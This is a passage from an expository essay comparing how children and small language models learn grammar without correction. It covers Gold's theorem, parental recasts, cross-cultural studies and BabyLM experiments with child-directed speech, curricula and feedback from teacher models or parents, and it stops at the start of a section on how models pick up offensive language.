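Many cognitive scientists have read the theorem as support for inborn knowledge of grammar. They argue that if children learn without negative evidence, they must start with limits on which languages they consider. Such limits would help. A child who assumed that no language limits the number of "verys" would ignore the numbered languages and choose Endless at once. But Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that the theorem has no bearing on whether the limits are inborn.

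Johnson also argues that success in Gold's model has little to do with a child's success in learning a language. Gold's learner has no deadline, but it must succeed on any stream of sentences, even one designed to mislead it by presenting only two sentences for years. Children hear ordinary conversation and learn their language in a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. They also don't need to end up with exactly their parents' grammar. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Kurt Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which doesn't stop people from adding up a bill.

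Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, replace the trickster with a speaker who picks each sentence at random, independently of the others, with some sentences likelier than others. If a computer program can calculate those probabilities, a learner with no special knowledge of language will almost certainly settle on exactly the right ones, without any correction. An earlier positive result by Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, relied on a method that no computer could carry out. Real speakers don't pick each sentence independently, since one remark usually follows from another. Hsu and colleagues also leave open how many sentences the learner would need.

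The probabilistic approach also suggests how a child could notice that something is missing. People say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store". Suppose a child starts with a simple rule that allows "gonna" wherever "going to" is possible, and expects "gonna" half the time. Recording something that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so under this rule she needs one bit to record the choice of "going to" every time someone says "I'm going to the store". A stricter rule that bans "gonna" before a place needs no bits for that choice, but the rule itself is longer. If the extra wording takes 50 bits, the stricter rule takes fewer bits in total after about 50 such sentences. A child who learned this way would overgeneralise at first and later stop, as real children do.

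Hsu and colleagues applied this method to 17 rules of English. It predicted that children could learn some of them within a few years, while others would take longer than a lifetime. The researchers treat the results as a ranking of difficulty, because the number of years depends on assumptions about the child's existing grammar. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) points out that a child must also distinguish ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones she hasn't heard. For example, she has probably never heard "The hippopotamus is asleep in the wardrobe", although it is grammatical.

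Some evidence suggests that people learn from not hearing a form. Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, asked children and adults to rate verbs with "un-" added. They gave lower ratings to faulty forms, such as "unclose", when the plain verb was common, perhaps because they had heard the verb often but never with "un-". They also gave lower ratings when a common word already expressed the meaning, as "open" does for "unclose".

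A learner may also be able to speak a language correctly without having identified it. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) require the learner only to produce new sentences that belong to the language. Suppose the language contains either all strings of letters or only those of even length. A learner that has heard only even-length strings can't be sure which language it is, but it can safely keep producing even-length strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any list of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new sentences that belong to the language, even if an adversary picks the examples.

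The learner may end up using only a narrow part of the language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a range of harder tasks, graded by how much of the language the learner must cover.

Language models learn without negative evidence, since nobody marks the bad sentences in their training text. GPT-BERT still did well on minimal pairs. It may not learn as a child does, but its results show that a learner can pick up a good deal of grammar without correction.

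### How parents respond to mistakes

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published a study of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents. The parents approved or disapproved of what the children said mostly according to whether it was true. When Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother replied, "That's right." When Sarah said, grammatically, "There's the animal farmhouse", her mother disagreed because the building was a lighthouse. Parents also seemed to understand badly formed questions about as often as well-formed ones, so the children had no obvious practical reason to improve their grammar. Brown and Hanlon noted that children raised this way still usually grow up to speak grammatically.

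When parents do correct a child's grammar, it doesn't always work. In 1966, David McNeill reported a conversation in which a boy said, "Nobody don't like me", and his mother told him to say "Nobody likes me". After they repeated this exchange eight times, the boy said he understood and tried again: "Nobody don't likes me."

In 1984, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues looked for subtler signals in recordings of 40 mothers with children aged two to five. Like Brown and Hanlon, they found that mothers' open approval didn't depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. But mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21 per cent of ungrammatical sentences, often correcting them, and only 12 per cent of grammatical ones. Mothers of the older children showed no such difference.

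Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that signals like this are too weak to be much use. With those percentages, a child who thinks a sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong should raise the chance that it is wrong to 64 per cent if her mother repeats it, and lower it to 47 per cent if she doesn't. Marcus calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably certain it was ungrammatical. He also argued that no signal of this kind reaches all children, at all ages, for all kinds of mistake, so children can't need such signals.

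Other responses are even vaguer. A parent who says "what?" may have noticed a grammatical mistake, or may not have heard the child. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* explains that researchers use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out what a response was about.

Matthew Saxton replied that the content of the response is what matters. In his account, a child who says "mouses" and immediately hears "mice" notices the contrast between the two words, and doesn't have to count how often her mother repeats her. Saxton tested this in 1997 with invented verbs, such as "pell", with the past tense "pold". Some children heard "pold" and repeated it, while others had to try to form the past tense before hearing the correct form. The children who tried first learned much better, and in 1998 Saxton and colleagues found the same result over five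 weeks.

Parents often recast what a child said, keeping the meaning but correcting the mistake. The contrast between the two versions shows where the mistake is. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults recast the children's mistakes more often than they repeated sentences without mistakes, and did so at similar rates for pronunciation, word choice and grammar. The children sometimes repeated the corrected part, and they objected if the adult had misunderstood them.

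Estimates of how often parents recast children's mistakes range from 15 per cent to almost half, according to *Of Mouses and Mans* (Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, 2024), but most of the studies involved few children. In an earlier paper, also titled *Of mouses and mans*, Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022) searched the recorded conversations of 223 children for eight irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet". The children got them right 92 per cent of the time. Adults gave the correct form after 27 per cent of the mistakes and never replaced a correct plural with a wrong one. A single recast is therefore much better evidence of a mistake than the repetitions that Marcus considered.

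The children made little immediate use of the recasts, though. After one, they were twice as likely to repeat their mistake as to say the correct word. Adults also repeated 16 per cent of the children's mistakes, saying "mouses" back, for example.

Waller and colleagues then tested recasts in a game in which three- and four-year-olds helped to repair a "dream machine" by counting things such as geese and snowmen. Some children heard the correct plural before their turn. Others heard it afterwards, which made it a recast if they had made a mistake. Only the first group clearly improved, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a simpler game, children improved with both methods, and recasts were no better than hearing the word first. The results in the 2024 paper, which came from more children, supported the same conclusion. The children in Saxton's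 experiments knew that they were there to learn new words, but a child who is busy playing a game or telling her father about some mice may not notice a correction.

A child who says "mouses" will probably learn "mice" even if nobody corrects her, since Ramscar and Yarlett found that children can arrive at correct irregular plurals without feedback. In their account, young children have had so much practice adding "-s" that it interferes when they try to say "mice". As they hear more regular and irregular plurals, the interference disappears and they can say the irregular word they remember.

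Eric Lenneberg described a more extreme case in 1962. An eight-year-old boy had never been able to speak because of a condition he was born with, but he understood English well. Nobody can correct the grammar of a child who doesn't talk, so correction can't be essential, at least for learning to understand a language.

### Talking with babies

Babies seem to learn much less from recordings of speech than from people. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American babies 12 short sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. After about five hours in all, the babies could distinguish two Mandarin consonants that sound alike to English speakers, and did so as well as babies in Taiwan. Other babies who got the same material on video or as sound alone showed no measurable learning.

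The recordings presumably contained the information the babies needed. Models such as Coral's train only on audio, though far more of it, and learn to distinguish speech sounds. The live speakers may therefore have helped mainly by holding the babies' attention.

It also matters whether the speaker responds to the child. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found that two-year-olds could learn new verbs from an adult on a video call as well as from one in the room, but not from a recording of an adult talking to another child. Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade found something similar with babbling in 2008. They asked mothers of nine-month-olds to respond with particular patterns of sound. The babies began to use these patterns in their own babbling if their mothers responded just after they babbled, but not if the responses came at unrelated times.

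Outside the laboratory, researchers count conversational turns, in which an adult and a child respond to each other within a few seconds. Rachel Romeo and colleagues found in 2018 that four- to six-year-olds who took more turns at home had better language skills and showed more activity in a language area of the brain while listening to stories. The number of words they heard from adults did not explain these differences. But a talkative child also gets more replies, so good language skills might lead to more turns rather than the reverse. An experiment by Naja Ferján Ramírez and colleagues (2020) is better evidence that talking with children improves their language. The researchers coached randomly chosen parents to talk with their babies more, and at 18 months those babies had larger vocabularies than babies whose parents were not coached.

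Parents also adapt what they say to what the child knows, which is a form of selection. Deb Roy recorded most of what his son heard at home in the first three years. He and his colleagues found that adults used a given word in shorter and shorter sentences until the boy first said it, and then in longer ones again.

### Children whom adults seldom address

Most of these studies took place in North America, where many parents treat babies as partners in conversation. Adults elsewhere often change their voices for babies too, but how much they talk to them varies widely. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues reported in 2019 that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, people spoke directly to a child under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. Marisa Casillas and colleagues (2020) recorded ten children under three in a Tseltal Maya village in Mexico and found that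 people spoke directly to them for about 3.6 minutes an hour, roughly a third of the North American figure. The Tseltal children still babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages.

Children in such communities overhear a lot of conversation, and toddlers can learn from it. In experiments by Nameera Akhtar and colleagues in 2001, two-year-olds learned a new word by overhearing an adult use it with someone else.

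Overheard speech may be less useful than speech to the child, at least for early vocabulary. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied Yucatec Maya children in 2012 and found that those whom adults spoke to more at age two knew more words a year later. The amount of speech they overheard made no such difference. This is consistent with the Tseltal result, because a child can reach the main milestones on time and still know fewer words. The Tseltal study also had only ten children, too few to rule out a moderate delay.

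Elika Bergelson and colleagues (2023) compared 1,001 children up to the age of four, using more than 40,000 hours of recordings from 12 countries. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech themselves. The mother's education, often used as a sign of a family's social class, made no clear difference to how much the children spoke. The study relied on software that counted speech sounds, so it can't show how good the children's grammar was or whether the adults were talking to the children. It also can't show whether adult talk makes children talk more or talkative children lead adults to talk more.

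Some communities teach children to talk differently from how North American parents do. Bambi Schieffelin, who lived with the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea in the 1970s, found that adults hardly spoke to babies because they thought babies couldn't understand. Once a child could say the words for "mother" and "breast", adults began giving her whole sentences to repeat to someone else, many of them for asking, teasing or standing up to people. The adults taught her what to say to whom, and she learned much of the grammar in the process.

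### A language without fluent adults

Deaf children in Nicaragua developed the grammar of a new language with no adult able to correct it. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and used gestures worked out with their families. A school in Managua then brought many deaf children together and tried, with little success, to teach them spoken Spanish. But the children signed to one another in the playground and on the bus, and their signing became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

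Children who joined later made the language more systematic. Ann Senghas and colleagues (2004) asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. The first group of signers often showed the rolling and the downward movement in one gesture, as hearing people do. Those who joined later usually made separate signs for "roll" and "down", like the separate words of a spoken language. They had gone beyond what the older children showed them, so they can't have learned this by imitation or correction.

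A hearing boy known as Jim, whose deaf parents didn't sign to him, had heard English mainly from television. Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues reported in 1981 that, at nearly four, he put words together in odd ways that were not typical of younger children. His speech improved quickly once an adult began talking with him regularly. One boy is weak evidence, but his case fits the finding that babies learned Mandarin sounds from people and not from a screen.

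### What children do to get help

Children also influence how much help they get. Caroline Rowland and colleagues included this idea in a framework, published in 2025, that combines evidence from linguistics, psychology, neuroscience and computing to explain how children learn language so fast. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the framework attributes this speed less to how much information children receive than to how they learn from it. Their social, mental and physical skills keep developing, and each new skill changes what they can learn next.

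Learning to walk, for example, can lead babies to hear more verbs without their mothers planning to teach them. Lana Karasik and colleagues found in 2014 that when 13-month-olds carried a toy over to their mothers, the mothers often suggested something to do with it, such as "Open it". They made fewer such suggestions when babies held up a toy without moving. Babies who could walk brought toys over more often than babies who crawled, so they heard more verbs at moments when the meaning was obvious.

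The framework helps explain many separate findings, but it doesn't test how much each skill contributes. Deaf children and blind children both acquire language if people around them use one they can perceive, so no single sense can be indispensable.

### What school adds

Schoolteachers correct children's language, but most children already speak fluently by the time they start school. The main new skill they learn there is reading, which introduces them to words they would seldom hear. Donald Hayes and Margaret Ahrens found in 1988 that children's books contain about 50 per cent more rare words than conversation between university graduates.

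Schoolchildren learn most of their new words outside vocabulary lessons. William Nagy and colleagues estimated in the 1980s that American schoolchildren learn about 3,000 words a year, far more than any teacher could explain. Machteld Swanborn and Kees de Glopper reviewed 20 experiments in 1999 and found that students learned about 15 per cent of the unfamiliar words they met in ordinary reading. Even at that low rate, a child who reads a lot can learn many words.

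Teachers also correct grammar, but often for a different reason from a parent who says "mice". A pupil who writes "Me and him went to the park" may be using the same grammar as everyone at home. The teacher shows her which forms people expect in an essay or a job application, which is closer to enforcing a norm than to teaching her to speak.

Schooling may also affect how well people understand grammar. Ewa Dąbrowska and James Street found in 2006 that some English-speaking adults with little education misunderstood passive sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man", thinking that the dog did the biting. Passives are more common in writing than in speech. Adults therefore differ in their command of their first language, and some of the difference may come from what they have read.

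### How much of this is teaching

In many families, adults name things for children, choose simple sentences, answer what the children say and often rephrase it without the mistakes. They rarely tell a child that a sentence is ungrammatical. Many adults therefore help children learn language, but it is misleading to say that children learn grammar because adults correct them. Tseltal children hear little speech meant for them and still start talking on time, and the children in Managua had no fluent adults to learn from.

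Children learn grammar with very little correction, so a lack of correction is a poor explanation for any weakness in a base model's grammar. The lack of anyone to talk to is a better candidate. Every child in these studies with normal language development lived among people who used language with one another, and could see who was talking to whom and what happened next.

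## What happens when models are taught the way children are

It would be unethical to raise a child without conversation to see what conversation contributes, but researchers can train two copies of a model on different language, or give one of them a teacher, and compare the results. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, call such experiments "controlled rearing". If children need so few words because they hear simple speech, hear language in a helpful order or have a responsive adult, adding one of these to a model's training might help it too. So far, most of these additions have done little to improve models' scores on grammar tests, although some have improved what models write.

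### Training on speech to children

In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa, a small model that predicts hidden words, on about 5 million words of speech to children. They tested it on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs like BLiMP but with simpler vocabulary. BabyBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa, a model of the same kind with 25 times as many weights and 6,000 times as much training text. Training on speech to children also worked better than training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Text written for children worked better still, so the advantage didn't depend on conversation.

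Feng and colleagues tried a wider range of text, training GPT-2 models on 29 million words each from recorded conversations with children, Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, or the BabyLM mixture. A fifth model learned from TinyDialogues, a collection of conversations with children that GPT-4 generated. On Zorro, the model trained on the BabyLM mixture scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by the one trained on subtitles, at 81. The other three all scored about 78. The model trained on real conversations with children was the worst at judging which words have similar meanings.

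The results were different for models that predict hidden words. Those trained on the invented conversations scored 79 per cent, and those trained on other text scored no more than 63. GPT-4's conversations are tidier than real transcripts, which contain broken-off sentences and transcription errors. Like the text in Cosmopedia, though, the invented conversations were written by a model trained on far more language than any child hears.

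Feng and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, not because they get better data. That is plausible, but the same speech could be valuable to a baby and of little use to a model. A sing-song voice may keep a baby listening, but a model processes every token regardless, and a transcript leaves out the voice.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained models on either speech to children or an equal amount of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German. Some models predicted the next word and others predicted hidden words. The choice of text made no difference on BLiMP. On Zorro, the next-word model did better when trained on speech to children, scoring 76 per cent against 69 per cent with Wikipedia. Part of that advantage came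 from test pairs involving questions, and questions make up 40 per cent of the English sentences in the transcripts. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, the models trained on Wikipedia did better in all three languages.

A test can favour one model by using words the model has seen more often. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new sentences using only words that appeared in both Wikipedia and the speech to children, with a balance of common and rare ones. For example, a model should give "arrives" a higher probability after "the farmer next to the guards" than after "the farmers next to the guards". Even when the words were chosen to suit speech to children, the models trained on Wikipedia scored 72 per cent in English, 86 in French and 83 in German, compared with 63, 78 and 73 for the models trained on speech to children.

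Padovani and colleagues suspect that variety is the reason. Parents often repeat themselves, so a model can predict their speech fairly well by memorising common phrases. Wikipedia has more varied sentences, which may lead a model to learn a general rule. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Models that relied less on word frequency tended to score higher, but the pattern could be due to chance.

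According to a 2024 review by Vera Kempe and colleagues, the evidence that child-directed speech helps children is also narrow. Much of it concerns the melody of speech and whether babies can tell child-directed speech from speech to adults.

### Finishing a child's sentence

In a minimal-pair test, a model chooses between two finished sentences. A toddler's main achievement is producing her own sentences, and a model might get better at that without getting better at the test.

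*Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2026) tested this with frames, common sentence openings that leave a gap to fill, such as "I like to play with my". Some linguists think children build their grammar from such frames. A 2003 study by Thea Cameron-Faulkner and colleagues found that over 65 per cent of what children hear starts with this kind of opening.

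Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained five models on 10 million words each and had each model complete 100 sentence openings, three times per opening. Half of the openings came from children's speech and half from educational web pages, and none was common in the models' training text. Another language model judged whether each completed sentence was acceptable. Bunzeck and Zarrieß had checked its judgements against those of experts.

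| Training text | Acceptable endings, children's openings | Acceptable endings, web openings | BLiMP | Agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 93% | 44% | 64% | 59% |
| Conversations invented by GPT-4 | 91% | 62% | 61% | 57% |
| BabyLM mixture | 81% | 38% | 67% | 83% |
| Educational web pages | 44% | 21% | 68% | 91% |
| Web sentences of six words or fewer | 60% | 38% | 62% | 53% |

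The model trained on educational web pages did best on both of these minimal-pair tests and worst at writing, even when the opening came from a web page. The models trained on speech to children and on invented conversations did worse on the tests but better at writing. They also learned to write acceptable sentences sooner. After a tenth of the training, the model trained on speech to children finished "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web-trained model continued with "be a few of the world".

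The web-trained model may have done worse partly because it wrote much longer sentences, which have more places to go wrong. Length doesn't seem to explain everything, because the model trained on short web sentences still did worse than the one trained on speech to children. The writing test measured only whether a sentence was acceptable by itself, so a model could do well by reusing a few safe endings. Nobody checked whether the models could hold a conversation.

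### Starting simple

Parents use longer sentences as their children grow, so children get easier language first. Machine learning researchers call a planned order of training data a curriculum. To test the order that children experience, Feng and colleagues sorted the recorded conversations by the child's age and trained GPT-2 on them. Training from youngest to oldest gave a score of 76 per cent on Zorro, compared with 78 per cent for the reverse order and 77 per cent for a random order. These differences are small enough to come from chance variation between training runs.

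Unlike a child, the model went through each of five age bands ten times before moving on. Still, other curricula have also been disappointing. Teams in the BabyLM competition have tried sorting sentences by how common their words are, or by how hard they are for another model to predict. Charpentier and colleagues report that curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but that the best entries changed the network or the training exercise.

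The order of sentences within a conversation may matter a little more. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the remarks in each real conversation, the models did slightly worse on grammar and word meanings. A learner can get little from a remark such as "the red one" without the question before it.

### Starting with a short memory

Another possibility is that the child's mind starts simple, even if the language it hears doesn't. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn grammar well partly because they can't hold much in mind. In this account, known as "less is more", a child who can take in only a few words at a time notices the basic patterns, while an adult is distracted by the complicated whole.

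Early experiments on neural networks gave conflicting results. In 1993, Elman reported that a small network could learn complex sentences only if it started with simple ones or with a limited memory. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found in 1999 that similar networks did better when trained on the full language from the start.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested the idea on a small GPT-2 model. They lowered the scores that decide how much its attention heads draw on distant tokens:

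adjusted score = original score − m × distance

The larger m is, the less influence distant tokens have on the model. The researchers started m at 1 and multiplied it by 0.6 after each pass through the training text. On the first pass, a token ten places back loses 10 points, which cuts its influence by a factor of about 22,000. By the tenth pass, m is about 0.01, and the same token keeps about 90 per cent of its influence.

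The table shows the models' Zorro scores after training on 5 million words of speech to children or on half a million sentences from Wikipedia.

| Memory during training | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| The same limit throughout | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Growing | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinking | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The last row shows that change alone can't explain the improvement, since a shrinking memory changes just as much as a growing one. The benefit also appeared with Wikipedia text, which suggests that it came from how the model learned and not from the kind of language.

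But the improvement was uneven. With speech to children, scores on one group of question-like sentences rose from 72 to 94 per cent. Scores on sentences that leave out a repeated word, such as "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more", fell from 73 to 43 per cent. Mita and colleagues suggest that a learner needs a longer memory from the start for these sentences. None of the models did better than chance on subject–verb agreement. Even the best overall score was far below the 78 per cent that Feng and colleagues got from a larger GPT-2 model with more speech to children, so it isn't clear that a growing memory would help a stronger model.

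### A teacher that writes back

All these models still learned only from text written before training began. In 2025, the BabyLM competition added an interaction track, in which a larger "teacher" language model could respond to what a small "student" model wrote with scores, comments or new text. Teams could not give the student access to the teacher's weights or probabilities. The student could receive no more than 100 million words, not counting repeated text, and write no more than 100 million.

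The organisers built an example for teams to beat. Its student was a GPT-2 model and its teacher was Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the training text into 20 parts, one for each round:

1. The student receives the first half of a passage and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher rewrites the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trains on the passage with the teacher's version, predicting each next token as usual.
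4. The student trains to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

The fourth step uses a method called SimPO. Let T be the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to the teacher's version, and S the same average for its own. With the organisers' settings, the preference loss is:

loss = ln(1 + e^(1 − 2(T − S)))

Suppose the student initially gives its own sentence the higher value, with T at −2.5 and S at −2.0. The loss is then 2.13, and it falls to 0.69 if training reverses the two values. The student is therefore trained both to imitate a better version and to avoid what it wrote. Parents do something similar when they recast a child's mistake, but they don't rewrite everything the child says.

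This help made little difference to the overall result. Scores were generally higher in the track where models learned from up to 100 million words of text alone. The best text-only model, a version of GPT-BERT, averaged 43.5 points across all the tests. But the text-only models often had better designs, so the organisers' two GPT-2 models make a fairer comparison. The one with a teacher averaged 37.3, and the one without 36.2. The model with a teacher did better on tests of how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's, such as which words take longer to read, but slightly worse on tests of language and knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on natural text.

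### Feedback on stories and conversations

The winning entry in the interaction track, *Once Upon a Time*, used scores instead of corrections. The student wrote more than 300,000 stories that all started in "a faraway land". Llama gave each story up to three points for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. Longer stories also earned a small bonus.

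A student model that had read 90 million words before the feedback stage ended up writing better stories, by the teacher's scores, than one that had read 500 million words and had no feedback. By that measure, the feedback stage helped at least as much as about 410 million more words of ordinary training, while giving the student less than a million words to read. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the student also wrote about 20 million words of its own to get this feedback. The same teacher, Llama, both rewarded the stories and judged the improvement, so the student may have partly learned to write the kind of story Llama scores highly.

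Grammar scores hardly changed. The clearest improvement outside storytelling was in tracking which objects are in which box, where the score rose from 30 to 33 per cent. Storytelling requires a similar skill, because the storyteller has to remember which character has which object.

Feedback also did little to improve the student model's writing until the model knew some language. A student trained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories to earn the bonus, but its quality scores barely changed.

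Small models have even more trouble with conversation. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, asked one of them what it liked to do in summer. The model repeated the question, then wrote that winter was about to begin and that "the months are hotter and colder". The researchers had a larger model rewrite a small model's replies to make them more coherent and less repetitive, and trained the small model to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent. Adjusting the larger model's language to the small model's level, as parents do with children, added little. Even with this training, models trained on fewer than 100 million words still had trouble keeping a conversation going.

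*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* describes a model trained only on conversation, using 10 million words of family transcripts cut into groups of three remarks. Given something a parent had said, the model picked the child's real reply over a random one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the BabyLM competition's own interaction model. It did much worse on BLiMP, a test of grammar, scoring 56 per cent against 72, but the competition's model had learned from far more text.

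The researchers then tried two ways of improving the model's replies. Training it directly on pairs of real and random replies raised its score from 64 to 68 per cent. Rewarding it for replies that resembled a larger model's, or that a larger model rated highly, lowered the score slightly. Neither method improved its grammar. The feedback in these experiments mostly improved what the researchers targeted, so we shouldn't expect rewards for good stories to improve subject–verb agreement as well.

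### Parents' replies as rewards

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Jing Liu, Marianne Schweitzer and Abdellah Fourtassi took feedback from real families instead of using Llama as a substitute parent. They first trained very small GPT-2 models, without feedback, on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of parents' speech to children.

The researchers then went through transcripts of conversations and used software to score how parents had replied to each thing a child said. They scored several kinds of reply separately:

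- Reusing the child's sentence structure, as when "He is a lion" gets the reply "She is a tiger".
- Asking for clarification, with "what?" or "huh?".
- Acknowledging the child, with "okay" or "yeah".
- Keeping to the child's topic.
- Responding warmly, for example with praise.

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model to predict from a child's sentence how the parent would reply. The small model then wrote sentences and learned from the reward model's scores in the same way. With clarification requests, a sentence scored well if a parent was unlikely to need to make one. Each small model got only one kind of feedback, so the researchers could separate effects that are always mixed in a family.

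An automatic classifier labelled the models' sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows the estimated change in the share of grammatical sentences, in percentage points, compared with models that had no feedback. The estimates control for sentence length and the number of non-words the models produced.

| Kind of feedback | After 1 million words of speech | After 10 million words |
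|---|---|---|
| Reuse of sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgement | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Warmth and praise | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Keeping to the topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The effect of acknowledgement was too small to rule out chance. The models trained on only 100,000 words gave erratic results, so here too feedback seemed to work only once a model had learned some language.

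Parents can teach grammar without meaning to, by reusing the structure of a child's sentence. They speak grammatically most of the time, so they are more likely to reuse the structure of a grammatical sentence than of an ungrammatical one. Reuse is therefore a sign that the child's sentence was grammatical.

Recasts may explain why, surprisingly, keeping to the topic made grammar worse. Suppose a child says "He a lion" and her father recasts it as "He is a lion". The meaning is almost the same, so his reply scores highly for keeping to the topic. A model rewarded for drawing such replies could learn to produce more sentences like "He a lion".

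The structure score for the same reply is quite different. It is calculated by listing the pairs of neighbouring parts of speech in each sentence, then dividing the number of shared pairs by the number in the longer list. "He a lion" has two pairs, pronoun–article and article–noun. "He is a lion" has three, pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. They share only article–noun, so the score is one third. If the child says "He is a lion" and her father answers "She is a tiger", all three pairs match and the score is 1.

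Turning a recast into a single number also removes the contrast that Saxton thought children learn from. The small model received only a number indicating whether its sentence was the kind that gets a good reply, without the parent's reply itself. The experiment therefore tests vague signals like those that Marcus thought too weak to be much use, and it doesn't show how much a model could learn from recasts themselves.

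### Better sentences, same test scores

These models wrote better sentences, but none of these kinds of feedback reliably improved their scores on BLiMP or Zorro, which test minimal pairs. The models trained on speech to children showed the same pattern.

One explanation is that the feedback changed which sentences the models wrote without changing their knowledge of grammar. After being rewarded for reusing structure, one model wrote "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck". A learner who sticks to sentences like these will make few mistakes but could still do badly on a grammar test.

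The other explanation is that minimal pairs test the wrong points of grammar. Reinforcement learning acts only on sentences the model produces, so it can correct the model's common mistakes, such as leaving out "is". BLiMP and Zorro mostly test points that linguists find interesting, and these overlap only partly with the mistakes that children make in speech. A model could learn a real rule about "is" without improving its score on these tests.

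Reinforcement learning did raise the small models' scores on BLiMP and Zorro, and made their writing more grammatical, when the researchers used a reward model trained on labelled sentences from those same tests. But that is close to teaching to the test, and no parent gives that kind of feedback. To decide between the two explanations, someone would need to list the mistakes a model makes before feedback, then test the same rules in sentences it would never have written by itself.

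### From the model back to the child

An improvement in a model shows that parents' replies contain information a learner could use, but not that children use it. The small model could get a score for every sentence it wrote, up to about six million sentences during training. By the estimate Johnson cites, a child hears fewer sentences than that while learning her language. Parents also don't respond to everything a child says.

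A child's task is harder in one way, because she has to work out what her mother's "what?" was about, while the model was given only its written sentence. But she also gets help from her mother's face, tone and gaze, which don't appear in the transcripts.

Drawing conclusions is even harder when a model fails to improve. Warmth and praise made the models' grammar worse but their sentences longer. Praise might help a baby by encouraging her to keep babbling, which gives her practice with sounds, but a language model doesn't have to learn to make sounds. All the models in this experiment also had the same very small design, and a different one might have made better use of the feedback.

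The result about sentence structure at least suggests an experiment with families. In a 2023 study, Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues found that children whose parents more often reused the children's sentence structures later had better grammar. The reuse may have helped, or children who already spoke well may have given their parents more sentences worth reusing. Researchers could find out by coaching randomly chosen parents to reuse their children's sentence structures more often, and comparing those children's grammar a year later with that of children whose parents weren't coached. Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues have already coached randomly chosen parents in this way to have more conversation with their children.

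## How children and models pick up offensive language

Tests such as BLiMP measure only grammar, so a model could pass them all and still write a grammatical insult such as "Your sister is an idiot". Language can also be judged by its range of styles, its truth and whether it is offensive, and exposure to more text affects each of these differently.

Grammar improves with exposure because nearly all writers follow the same rules, while their mistakes vary. A model trained on text with thousands of uses of "the dogs are" and occasional uses of "the dogs is" will be more likely to produce the first. Exposure also widens the range of styles a model can produce, which can include abuse. A model trained on sermons, recipes and football forums can continue any of them.

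Truth benefits less reliably, since a model can learn a popular mistake, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, as easily as a fact. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) matched news articles in GPT-2's training text to reliability ratings of the sites that published them. At least 12 per cent of the articles they could check came from sites of low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites also tended to publish more offensive pages, but the two faults can occur separately, as when a polite article gets its facts wrong.

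Training on more text can make a model either more or less offensive, depending on how much offensive language the text contains and where it appears.

### Why prediction teaches insults

Suppose that an insult follows a certain kind of opening in a share q of cases, and that a model gives it probability p. The model's average loss on this choice is:

average loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which happens only when p, the model's predicted probability of an insult, equals q, how often people write one. The loss is higher if the model predicts insults either less or more often than people write them.

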